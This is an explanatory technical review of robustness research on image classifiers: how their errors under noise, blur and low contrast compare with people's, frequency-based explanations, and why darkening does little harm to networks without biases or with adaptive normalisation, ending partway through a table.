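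People also disagree with each other, so a network's κ with people should be compared with the κ between two people. On pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found an average κ of 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, which is several years older than ResNet-50. Yet ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, had a κ of 0.711 with each other. A κ as low as 0.068 is good evidence that two observers work differently, though a high κ wouldn't prove that they work in the same way.

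The larger models of the 2021 study only partly changed this. On blurred pictures, Geirhos and colleagues found that the more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes resembled people's. They found no such link on noisy and low-contrast pictures, where the models that outperformed people did not make more humanlike mistakes. In the *LAION-C* experiments, κ between models and people was still below about 0.45. That figure is hard to interpret because no two people saw the same picture, so there is no κ between people to compare it with.

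### Noise, blur and contrast in each family of models

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used the human answers from 2021 to compare mistakes at matched difficulty. They scored every corruption setting by how far it lowered human accuracy:

Δ = (L − L₀) / s

Δ is (L − L₀)/s, where L is the average of ln(a / (1 − a)) over the participants and a is a participant's accuracy at a given setting. L₀ and s are the average and standard deviation of the same quantity for undamaged pictures. L₀ was 2.14, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy, and s was 0.28. If every participant scores 75%, L is 1.10 and Δ is −3.7. If they all score 50%, L is 0 and Δ is −7.6. A noise level and a blur width with the same Δ are equally hard for people.

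The scores fell into four groups, from almost normal to hopeless. Xu and colleagues excluded the hopeless group, in which people were only guessing, for example at 1% contrast or with a blur of 40 pixels. They then compared 31 models with people on the moderately hard and very hard settings. They measured error consistency and how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong category.

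On moderately noisy pictures, convolutional networks made mistakes much like people's, often giving the same wrong answer, but vision transformers did not. On very noisy pictures, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people (κ) fell to almost zero. Much of that drop probably occurred because such networks do badly under strong noise, which limits how high κ can be.

Blur was the only corruption on which vision transformers were closer to people than convolutional networks were, even at moderate strength. Under heavy blur, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people again fell to almost zero, while that of models trained on captioned pictures was exceptionally high. But when people misclassified a blurred picture, they tended to agree with each other on the wrong answer far more than any family of models agreed with them.

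Under low contrast, convolutional networks remained competitive with the other families even at the very hard settings. At 5% contrast, people agreed strongly about which pictures were still recognisable, but hardly at all about what the unrecognisable ones showed. A plausible explanation is that very low contrast makes an object invisible, whereas blur makes it look like something else.

Xu and colleagues found that the caption-trained models were the most consistently human-like across all the corruptions they tested. Convolutional networks came closer to people than vision transformers did on moderately hard pictures, but vision transformers came closer on very hard ones. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

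These family rankings may reflect training data as much as design. Nearly all the convolutional networks and transformers were trained only on ImageNet, while the caption-trained models were trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more. Xu and colleagues call the caption-trained models "vision-language models", but these are versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old, not the recent systems that answer questions in text. Xu and colleagues also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers. Their study can't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 make more human-like mistakes on noisy pictures.

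### From low contrast to the dark

None of these experiments darkened whole pictures evenly. The closest test was contrast reduction, which Geirhos and colleagues used in 2018. It moves pixel values towards mid-grey, whereas darkening a picture by scaling moves them towards black.

Low-contrast and darkened pictures may be fairly similar for a network, because subtracting a constant turns one into the other. They differ for a person, because the participants' eyes had adjusted to the mid-grey screen in front of them. A low-contrast picture was about as bright as that screen, but a darkened one would have been much dimmer. Geirhos and colleagues left out the 5% of photographs that were unusually dark or bright, because their brightness alone might make them harder for people to recognise.

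Darkened images could be easier or harder for people than low-contrast ones, depending on how the test is run. Human vision responds mainly to how bright something is compared with its surroundings. Darkening an image by scaling its brightness preserves those ratios, while reducing contrast shrinks them, so a person with time to adjust should find the darkened image easier. But someone who sees it on a monitor for only a fifth of a second, as in the experiment by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, may see only black.

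The eye needs much longer than that, about half an hour, to adjust fully to dim light. The pupil widens within seconds, which lets in several times as much light. The retina also becomes more sensitive, and vision passes from the cones, the receptors that provide colour and fine detail, to the rods, which respond to much weaker light.

Human vision in the dark relies on rods and shows less detail than daytime vision. The centre of the retina, where daytime vision is sharpest, has no rods, and elsewhere many rods share one nerve cell. Sharing reduces the effect of photon noise, which also affects cameras. If each of 100 rods catches one photon on average, the signal-to-noise ratio of each is only 1, but their sum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so its ratio is 10. The resulting image is ten times as coarse in each direction. Sharing therefore reduces noise but adds blur,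 which might be one reason why people are so good at recognising blurred objects, though none of these experiments tested the idea.

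## Why noise and blur do damage

The usual explanation for why noise and blur make classifiers less accurate is that many networks depend on fine detail that people hardly use, which noise can cover and blur can remove. Researchers have tested this idea by studying images and networks one spatial frequency at a time. The idea explains a good deal about the effects of noise and blur, but much less about why some networks lose less accuracy than others.

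### Splitting an image into frequencies

A row of two pixels with values 50 and 54 can be written as an average of 52 plus a ripple of −2 and +2. The Fourier transform does the same for a whole picture, rewriting the grid of pixels as a sum of regular ripples, each with its own frequency, direction, height and position. Adding the ripples back together restores the picture exactly.

Researchers often count frequency in cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, a ripple of 7 cycles has bright bands 32 pixels apart, while the finest ripple, at 112 cycles, alternates from one pixel to the next. Each doubling of frequency is an octave.

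In photographs, the height of the ripples is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is the frequency. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard approximation. Gaussian noise has the same average height at every frequency, so the ratio of the picture's ripples to the noise halves each time the frequency doubles. In the first row of the table, the noise is set to the same height as the picture's finest ripples.

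| Frequency (cycles per image) | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture's ripples relative to the noise | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with noise four times as strong | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Height left after Gaussian blur, σ = 3 pixels | 84% | 50% | 6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Noise hides the finest detail first, then coarser structure as it gets stronger. Blur removes detail in the same order. Neither would have much effect on a classifier that used only the broadest shading.

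Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that fine detail is useful for classification. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after removing most of the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, or most of the low ones. With only low frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. With only high frequencies left, accuracy was above 50%, although people could see almost nothing in the pictures. Ordinary training does not stop a network from using such detail, because the detail helps it classify clean photographs.

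### Adding one ripple at a time

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added a single ripple to every test image, measured the error rate, and then did the same with the next ripple:

x′ = x + r · v · U

U is a ripple with one frequency and one direction, scaled so that the squares of its values sum to 1. The number v sets the ripple's strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. In the heat map of results, each point represents one ripple and its colour shows the error rate. The lowest frequencies are at the centre.

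For ImageNet, v was 15.7, which changes a typical pixel by 15.7/224, or 0.07, when spread over 224 × 224 pixels. This is slightly less than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. An ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some ripples cut its accuracy to below 30%. The published map stops at 31 cycles per image in each direction, so the sensitivity starts at frequencies well below those of the finest detail.

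A ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures was much less sensitive to the higher frequencies on the map, but more sensitive to the lowest ones.

A strong, regular ripple looks a bit like corduroy or a metal grille, so a network might misread it for reasons that have nothing to do with grain. Yin and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also testing random noise restricted to a range of frequencies. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one on the lowest-frequency noise, but the noise-trained network was far better on high-frequency noise. The result therefore doesn't depend on regular stripes.

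### The side effects of training on noise

Yin and colleagues then tested their networks on ImageNet-C corruptions. For the noise-trained ResNet-50, they had added Gaussian noise to the training photographs, with a σ anywhere from 0 to 0.4. A third version had a filter in front of it that removed all frequencies above 22 cycles per image in either direction. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the five severities. (The ordinary network does better on noise here than in the original benchmark, partly perhaps because Yin and colleagues didn't use the benchmark's compressed image files.)

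| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained with noise | Low-pass filter in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.8 |
| Contrast reduction | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 |

The gain of 25 points on Gaussian noise was expected, since the network had trained on it. The network also gained 10 points on glass blur, even though the training pictures contained no added blur. A network that has learned to do without fine detail should cope better whether noise covers that detail or blur removes it. However, the gain was small for defocus blur, and there was none for zoom blur.

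Noise training also lowered accuracy by about 9 points on low-contrast pictures and 10 on foggy ones. Yin and colleagues say this trade-off arises because fog and contrast reduction mostly change the low frequencies, which the noise-trained network relies on more.

This explanation makes sense for fog but is less clear for contrast. Reducing contrast shrinks every ripple by the same factor, and the change is largest at low frequencies only because those ripples were already the largest. Alternatively, a network trained on noise may learn to ignore faint variation, which is all a low-contrast picture contains. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

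The filtered network shows that fine detail is only part of the problem with noise. Its filter lets through 45 × 45 of the 224 × 224 ripples, which blocks about 96% of the noise's energy and cuts the noise's typical size to a fifth. But accuracy on noisy pictures rose only from 44.9% to 49.0%. The little coarse grain that got through was still enough to cause errors in a network that had never trained on grainy pictures. The filter worked better than noise training on blurred pictures.

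In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) smoothed the output of the network's first layer instead of the picture, by penalising large differences between neighbouring values during training. Adding the penalty lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9% on a version of ImageNet with 100 categories. The network improved on all the corruptions that mainly affect high frequencies but got worse on fog and contrast reduction. Its error on clean images rose from 11.8% to 14.8%, which is further evidence that fine detail helps classifiers.

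Frequency is not all that matters, because training on low-frequency noise can make a network worse at handling fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency ripples, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest severity and from 74% to 46% at the strongest. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because the low frequencies contain most of the picture.

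The trade-off is also avoidable. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added ripples of all frequencies to AugMix, a training method that blends several altered copies of each picture. At one ripple strength, the network's error on rippled CIFAR-10 images averaged 9%, compared with 28% for standard AugMix and 46% for ordinary training. Its average error on the usual corruptions fell from 10.9% with standard AugMix to 9.9%. In a harder version of the test with 100 categories, the only substantial losses were on contrast reduction and impulse noise.

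The loss on impulse noise is odd, because any noise pattern is a sum of ripples that the network had learned to withstand. Soklaski and colleagues ask how reliable the Fourier view of robustness is. A network's response to a sum of ripples needn't resemble its responses to each one alone.

### The band that people use

Critical-band masking, a method from hearing research, measures which frequencies an observer needs. If noise at some pitch stops a listener from detecting a tone, the listener must be using that pitch to detect it. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) applied the same logic to object recognition in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

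They turned 1,100 ImageNet photographs grey, cut the contrast to 20% and added Gaussian noise restricted to one of seven octave-wide bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. The noise had four strengths, from σ = 0.02 to 0.16, and some pictures had no noise. Fourteen people recruited online sorted the pictures, with no time limit, into the 16 everyday categories that Geirhos and colleagues had used. They also tested 76 networks on the same task.

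For each of seven bands, Subramanian and colleagues found the threshold, the noise strength at which accuracy dropped to 50%. A low threshold means the observer needs that band. They fitted a bell curve to the seven results and took its width at half height as the width of the observer's "channel".

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, spanning about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found a similar width for recognising letters and detecting simple striped patterns. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98 octaves, for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' channels as two to four times as wide as the human one, although the widest is nearly six times as wide.

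A wider channel lets in more noise. White noise is equally strong at every frequency, but a picture contains many more fine ripples than coarse ones, so most of its energy is at high frequencies. A one-octave channel, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, lets in about 15% of the noise's total energy, while a 2.3-octave channel with the same centre lets in about 46%. The actual difference is probably smaller, because the networks' channels tend to centre on lower frequencies, but it still helps explain why people tolerated several times as much noise as the networks of 2017 and 2018.

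A wide channel is useful on a clean picture because the extra frequencies provide extra evidence, which may be one reason networks use them. But an ordinary network seems unable to ignore a frequency once noise has covered it.

The measurement has some weaknesses as a comparison. Most of the networks had trained on colourful, high-contrast photographs, so grey pictures at 20% contrast were unfamiliar even without noise. The method also gives little information about blur. Gaussian blur with a σ of 3 pixels reduces the height of every ripple in the human channel by at least 94%, yet people recognise objects under much stronger blur. They can apparently switch to lower frequencies when the usual ones are missing. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to a frequency and removing that frequency give different results in people.

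They also suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Their own data on adversarial attacks are evidence against this, since the networks trained most against attacks had the widest channels. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the idea directly, beginning with existing convolutional networks that had learned to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. The more a network relied on the human channel, the better it resisted attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

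Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on that channel. They scrambled the positions of all the ripples outside it in 30% or 50% of the training pictures, so that only the ripples inside the channel still lined up into edges. The networks came to rely more on the human channel, but they were less robust to adversarial attacks than ordinary networks. Training networks to rely on low frequencies helped a little at best. The near-perfect correlation was therefore not causal, at least for adversarial attacks. Shao and colleagues did not test random noise or blur.

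### Texture and small shapes

Another version of the explanation is that classifiers rely on texture, such as fur, bark or scales. Texture is largely fine, repeated detail, so noise and blur both damage it, while the outline of a large object survives. In 2019, Geirhos and other researchers used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another to argue that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. Their measure, shape bias, is the share of answers that match the shape among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People score about 0.96 and a standard ResNet-50 about 0.21.

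Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in those pictures also covers the background, so it takes up more area than the shape, and that it often contains outlines of its own. Participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt small shapes too. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. Twenty people took part. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original pictures.

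| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP (trained on captioned pictures) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the small shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel.

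However, the treatments weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures, a similar smoothing filter left about half of a picture's texture, while shuffling with a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of its shape. Comparing observers is more reliable than comparing kinds of information, because every observer saw the same pictures. When the filter smoothed the texture, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%.

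It may not matter much whether the fine detail that a network uses counts as texture or as small shapes, because noise and blur damage both. The distinction does matter for the remedy, because if reliance on texture were causing the errors, teaching a network to use shape should make it more robust.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained a small ResNet on photographs from 20 ImageNet categories, with various additions. These included edge maps, which are line drawings of the objects' contours, and stylised photographs, which a program had repainted in the style of a painting. The network was shown 100 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and the middle column shows how many it classified by shape.

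| Added to the training | Answers by shape (of 100) | Mean accuracy on 15 corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 71.6 |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps made the network use shape far more often but slightly lowered its accuracy on corrupted pictures. The most robust network was among those that used shape least. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised pictures improve robustness because they make the training more varied, and that greater use of shape is a by-product.

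An ordinary network evidently learns some features that survive blur and noise but gives them too little weight. Researchers froze such a network's filters and adjusted only the settings that rescale and shift each filter's output, using pictures with the type of blur or noise being tested. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% under Gaussian blur and from 61% to 83% under speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas.

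### Blurring the input on purpose

Blur lowers accuracy, but it can also make a model's mistakes more like people's. Wolff and colleagues discovered this while studying Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had adapted to classify pictures. Imagen's mistakes were unusually human-like, and one suggested explanation was that it had learned to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail.

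They therefore took OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer trained on captioned pictures, and either shrank or blurred the test images without retraining the model. The images and human answers came from the 17 datasets that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2021.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
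| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred with σ = 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shrinking the pictures alone gave OpenCLIP a higher error consistency with humans than Imagen had, so Imagen's ability to generate pictures may have had little to do with its human-like mistakes. Blurring the pictures raised OpenCLIP's error consistency even more, and it also helped nearly all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tried. Beyond a certain strength, more blur made the mistakes less human-like.

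These gains in error consistency came with a 6-point drop in accuracy. Error consistency can rise while accuracy falls because it doesn't measure how good a model is. Without blur, OpenCLIP can use fine detail to classify some pictures that people get wrong. Blur removes that detail, so the model fails on more of the pictures that people get wrong.

The match in accuracy alone might explain part of the gain, since unequal accuracies limit how high error consistency can be. But even with accuracies of 78% and 72%, that limit is about 0.84, far above both scores. The rise in shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96 also suggests that the model was using different evidence.

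Wolff and colleagues think the blur imitates human eyesight. The lens of the eye and the first stages of visual processing weaken fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, as in these experiments. They compared various blurs with a standard model of how faint a striped pattern people can detect at each spatial frequency. The blur that fit best had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that made OpenCLIP's mistakes most human-like.

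They also present their result as consistent with the narrow human channel that Subramanian and colleagues found, but the two results are hard to reconcile. In an image 224 pixels wide, a blur of 2.5 pixels leaves about 15% of a ripple's height at 28 cycles per image and less than 0.1% at 56, which removes most of the band that people supposedly depend on. Viewing time may partly explain the discrepancy, since Subramanian and colleagues set no time limit. The frequencies people use seem to depend on the test conditions.

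### Differences between networks

If reliance on fine detail causes the errors, networks that rely on it less should be more robust. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained, all without photographs from outside ImageNet. When researchers compare networks of different designs, they can mistake an effect of the design for an effect of frequency.

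Across all 48 networks, accuracy on pictures with only low frequencies had no meaningful correlation with robustness to corruptions. Networks that could recognise at least a few pictures from high frequencies alone tended to be more robust, the opposite of what one would expect. Shape bias didn't predict robustness either, and the width of the critical band predicted it poorly, with many exceptions.

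Two details qualify this result. Networks trained against adversarial attacks followed different trends from the others. Without them, networks that made good use of low frequencies tended to be moderately more robust. Gavrikov and Keuper also averaged over many corruptions, including fog and contrast reduction, which could have hidden a link that held only for noise and blur. Still, a network's reliance on fine detail isn't enough to predict how well it will handle damaged pictures in general.

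Most of this evidence comes from ResNets and other networks from before 2022. Some evidence suggests that design matters in newer networks. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that the step in which a vision transformer mixes information between patches gradually weakens high frequencies. This could explain the transformer's relatively narrow channel in the masking experiment, but so could its training data.

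Training on captioned pictures doesn't remove the sensitivity to fine detail. According to *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), CLIP is much more sensitive to small changes at middle and high frequencies than at low ones. An attack restricted to low frequencies had to change pixels by up to 16 levels to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack of 2 levels. Both attacks used adversarial changes, so the results don't show how much accuracy CLIP would lose to ordinary grain.

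## Why darkening does little damage

Unlike blur, darkening an image by scaling its pixel values weakens fine detail and broad shading by the same factor. That doesn't explain why a network gives the same answer when all of its inputs have shrunk. The best-supported explanations are the arithmetic inside the network and the variety of its training photographs. Both explanations have limits, and older networks lose a lot of accuracy when the darkening is strong enough.

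### Darkening is the larger change

Darkening changes the pixel values more than noise does, both in the six-pixel row and in a full-size picture, so a smaller change cannot explain why it does little damage. A full-size picture corresponds to a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each pixel value. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values.

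If the root mean square of the pixel values is 0.5, the picture lies 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194 units, from pure black. Multiplying the pixel values by 0.1 moves the picture nine tenths of that distance, or about 175 units. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves it about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39 units, ignoring clipping. Darkening therefore moves the picture about 4.5 times as far. Noise would need a σ of 0.45 to move it as far as darkening does, and the harshest setting in ImageNet-C is 0.38.

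Larger changes don't necessarily cause more errors. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, multiplied the pixel values of 50,000 ImageNet photographs by factors between 0.5 and 2.9. Halving the values moves the example picture 97 units, and it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 85.8% to 80.0%. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C moves the same picture between 31 and 147 units, and it cost ResNet-50 about 47 points on average. (The network had probably trained on many of Hu and colleagues' photographs, since its accuracy on clean ones is usually about 76%.)

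The direction of the change must therefore matter more than its size. Scaling down a picture's pixel values moves it straight toward black, while noise moves it in a random direction, which is almost never close to the direction of black.

### Networks without biases

The line to black is special because of how networks calculate. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, called a bias, to each sum. It then usually applies a ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

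Suppose that a network has no biases, and multiply its input by a positive number α. Every weighted sum in the first layer is then multiplied by α. The ReLU preserves the factor, because max(0, αz) = α max(0, z), and the next layer receives its old inputs times α. Taking the maximum or the average of neighbouring values also preserves the factor, as does adding a layer's input to its output, which ResNets do. For the whole network,

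f(αx) = αf(x)

Darkening shrinks all the category scores by the same factor, so the highest one stays highest. The softmax outputs do change. If the scores are 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7, scaling them by 0.1 lowers the top output from 0.87 to 0.43. Darkening is mathematically guaranteed to leave the answer unchanged for any weights, but there is no such guarantee for noise or blur.

The rule fails when the network has biases. Suppose the weighted sums for "cat" and "dog" are 6 and 4, and "dog" has a bias of 1. On the original picture, "cat" wins by 6 to 5. At α = 0.1 the sums are 0.6 and 0.4, the bias is still 1, and "dog" wins by 1.4 to 0.6. In general, scaling a picture by α has the same effect on the answer as dividing every bias in the network by α, so darkening to a tenth is like making every bias ten times as large. Mild darkening may change little if the biases are small, but in a nearly black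 picture the biases almost entirely determine the answer.

In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained two otherwise identical ResNet-50s on ImageNet, one with biases and one without. They then darkened the test images by multiplying them by smaller and smaller numbers. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Multiplier | With biases | Without biases |
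|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| 0.1 | 47.3 | 73.8 |
| 0.05 | 21.8 | 73.8 |
| 0.025 | 3.4 | 73.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 73.8 |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy on the original images by 1.6 points but made the network completely insensitive to scaling. Its accuracy was the same even at a multiplier of 0.0001. An ordinary image file would round every pixel to zero at that level, so the software must have kept fractional values. The images therefore still contained essentially all of their information at a multiplier of 0.1, where the network with biases lost 28 points.

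Among networks with biases, the loss of accuracy varied a lot. At the same multiplier, accuracy fell only from 88% to 80% for a small network trained on handwritten digits, but from 68% to 4% for a ResNet-18 trained on tiny photographs in 100 categories. The effect of darkening also depends on how large the biases are relative to the weighted sums.

Geng and colleagues also gave several well-known networks a completely black image. All of them gave some categories higher scores than others, and a vision transformer did so strongly. A network without biases gives every category the same score for a black image, because all its sums are zero.

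### Subtracting the average brightness

Most software standardises a picture before the network receives it, by subtracting a fixed mean m from each value and dividing by a fixed standard deviation s. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, use means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. These constants stay the same however dark the picture is. For a darkened picture, the result is

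(αx − m)/s = α(x − m)/s − (1 − α)m/s

The first term is the standardised original at reduced contrast, and the second is a constant shift. With m = 0.45, s = 0.225 and α = 0.1, the shift is −0.9 × 0.45/0.225, which equals −1.8. Values that ran from −2.0 for black to 2.4 for white now run from −2.0 to about −1.6.

Standardisation doesn't undo darkening. Subtracting the mean works like an extra bias, so even a network with no biases of its own is no longer guaranteed to classify the image the same way when someone darkens the file.

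This complicates Geng and colleagues' results, because they don't say whether they scaled the images before or after subtracting the mean. Accuracy could stay perfectly constant only if they scaled afterwards or didn't subtract a mean at all. Scaling afterwards would have pulled the images towards an average grey, which reduces their contrast rather than darkening them. Geng and colleagues describe the scaling as a change in contrast.

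In *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) blended photographs with flat colours, using 60% photograph and 40% colour. Every blend loses the same amount of contrast and only the added constant differs, which helps to separate the effects of the two. Blending with black is the same as scaling by 0.6, and blending with mid-grey is ordinary contrast reduction. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

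| Network | Original | Black | Mid-grey | White | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 51.7 |
| VGG-19 | 82.5 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 73.5 | 52.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 75.9 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 66.4 |
| AlexNet | 71.6 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 11.6 |

The figures for black look reliable, because Hu and colleagues got almost the same results a year later by scaling by a factor of 0.6 (82.8% for ResNet-50 and 63.7% for AlexNet).

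Whether the constant was black or grey made little difference for ResNet-50. Darkening lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and the equivalent contrast reduction lowered it by 3.9. A green constant lowered it by 34 points with the same loss of contrast, so the tint caused the harm.

Hu and Shi suspect that the training set contains too many green pictures. Another plausible reason is that many filters compute differences. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, or green from red, gives the same output when both values rise equally. A green tint changes the difference between red and green, but adding grey doesn't. This experiment didn't test either explanation.

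A network can also be designed to handle both scaling and a constant shift. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) discusses such designs for denoising networks. The designers leave out the biases to handle scaling. To handle the shift, they also constrain each filter's weights so that a flat input comes out unchanged. This design is incompatible with batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers.

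### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the outputs of a layer so that they have a standard average and spread:

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here z is a filter's output, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. During training, the layer calculates μ and σ from the current batch of pictures. After training, it normally uses fixed values estimated from the training set (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*).

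With fixed values, the layer multiplies by one constant and adds another, so it can't adapt to a dark picture. Suppose a filter's outputs had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and darkening halves them all. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the layer should produce a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but it now produces a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the outputs follow a bell curve, the share that passes through the next ReLU falls from 50% to about 2%.

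Sayem nevertheless attributes part of the tolerance of darkening in the tests on camouflaged animals to batch normalisation, but didn't test the idea. Going by the arithmetic, the layer's direct effect doesn't seem to contribute. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, and it classified the darkened and brightened photographs more accurately than the ordinary version. The two may also have been trained differently, so this doesn't prove that batch normalisation does harm, but it does show that a network can tolerate moderate darkening without it.

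Layers that calculate their statistics from the picture at hand are different. Instance normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of each filter's output over a single picture. If darkening turns every output z into αz + b, then

((αz + b) − (αμ + b)) / ασ = (z − μ)/σ

and both the factor and the shift disappear. Placed right after the first set of filters, such a layer should cancel digital darkening almost entirely, apart from rounding and effects at the picture's edges.

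Vision transformers generally use layer normalisation, which can cancel a factor that multiplies all the numbers describing a patch. However, the network usually adds a fixed code for the patch's position before normalising, and that code doesn't shrink when the picture gets darker. Layer normalisation should therefore cancel only part of the effect of darkening.

The available measurements don't test these derivations directly. When Benz and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with instance normalisation instead of batch normalisation, average accuracy rose from 74.0% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, but fell from 40.2% to 34.4% on ImageNet-C. They don't give separate figures for brightness or contrast, and neither benchmark includes darkening. Accuracy may have fallen on ImageNet-C because instance normalisation discards differences in overall brightness and contrast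 that can help to tell 1,000 categories apart.

### Recalculating the statistics on degraded pictures

Batch normalisation can also adapt if someone recalculates μ and σ from the degraded test pictures, which needs no labels or retraining. If every picture in the batch has been scaled by the same factor, the recalculated statistics change to match, and the layer should cancel the darkening.

Benz and colleagues recalculated the statistics from 32 pictures with the same corruption. The table gives the accuracy of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10-C at severity 3. The last column is for a network trained on the corruption being tested, which roughly indicates the best achievable accuracy.

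| Corruption | Fixed statistics (%) | Recalculated (%) | Trained on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 |
| Glass blur | 51.2 | 62.5 | 87.6 |
| Contrast reduction | 80.6 | 80.6 | 91.6 |
| Defocus blur | 83.1 | 83.0 | 91.7 |
| Brightening | 90.4 | 82.6 | 91.6 |

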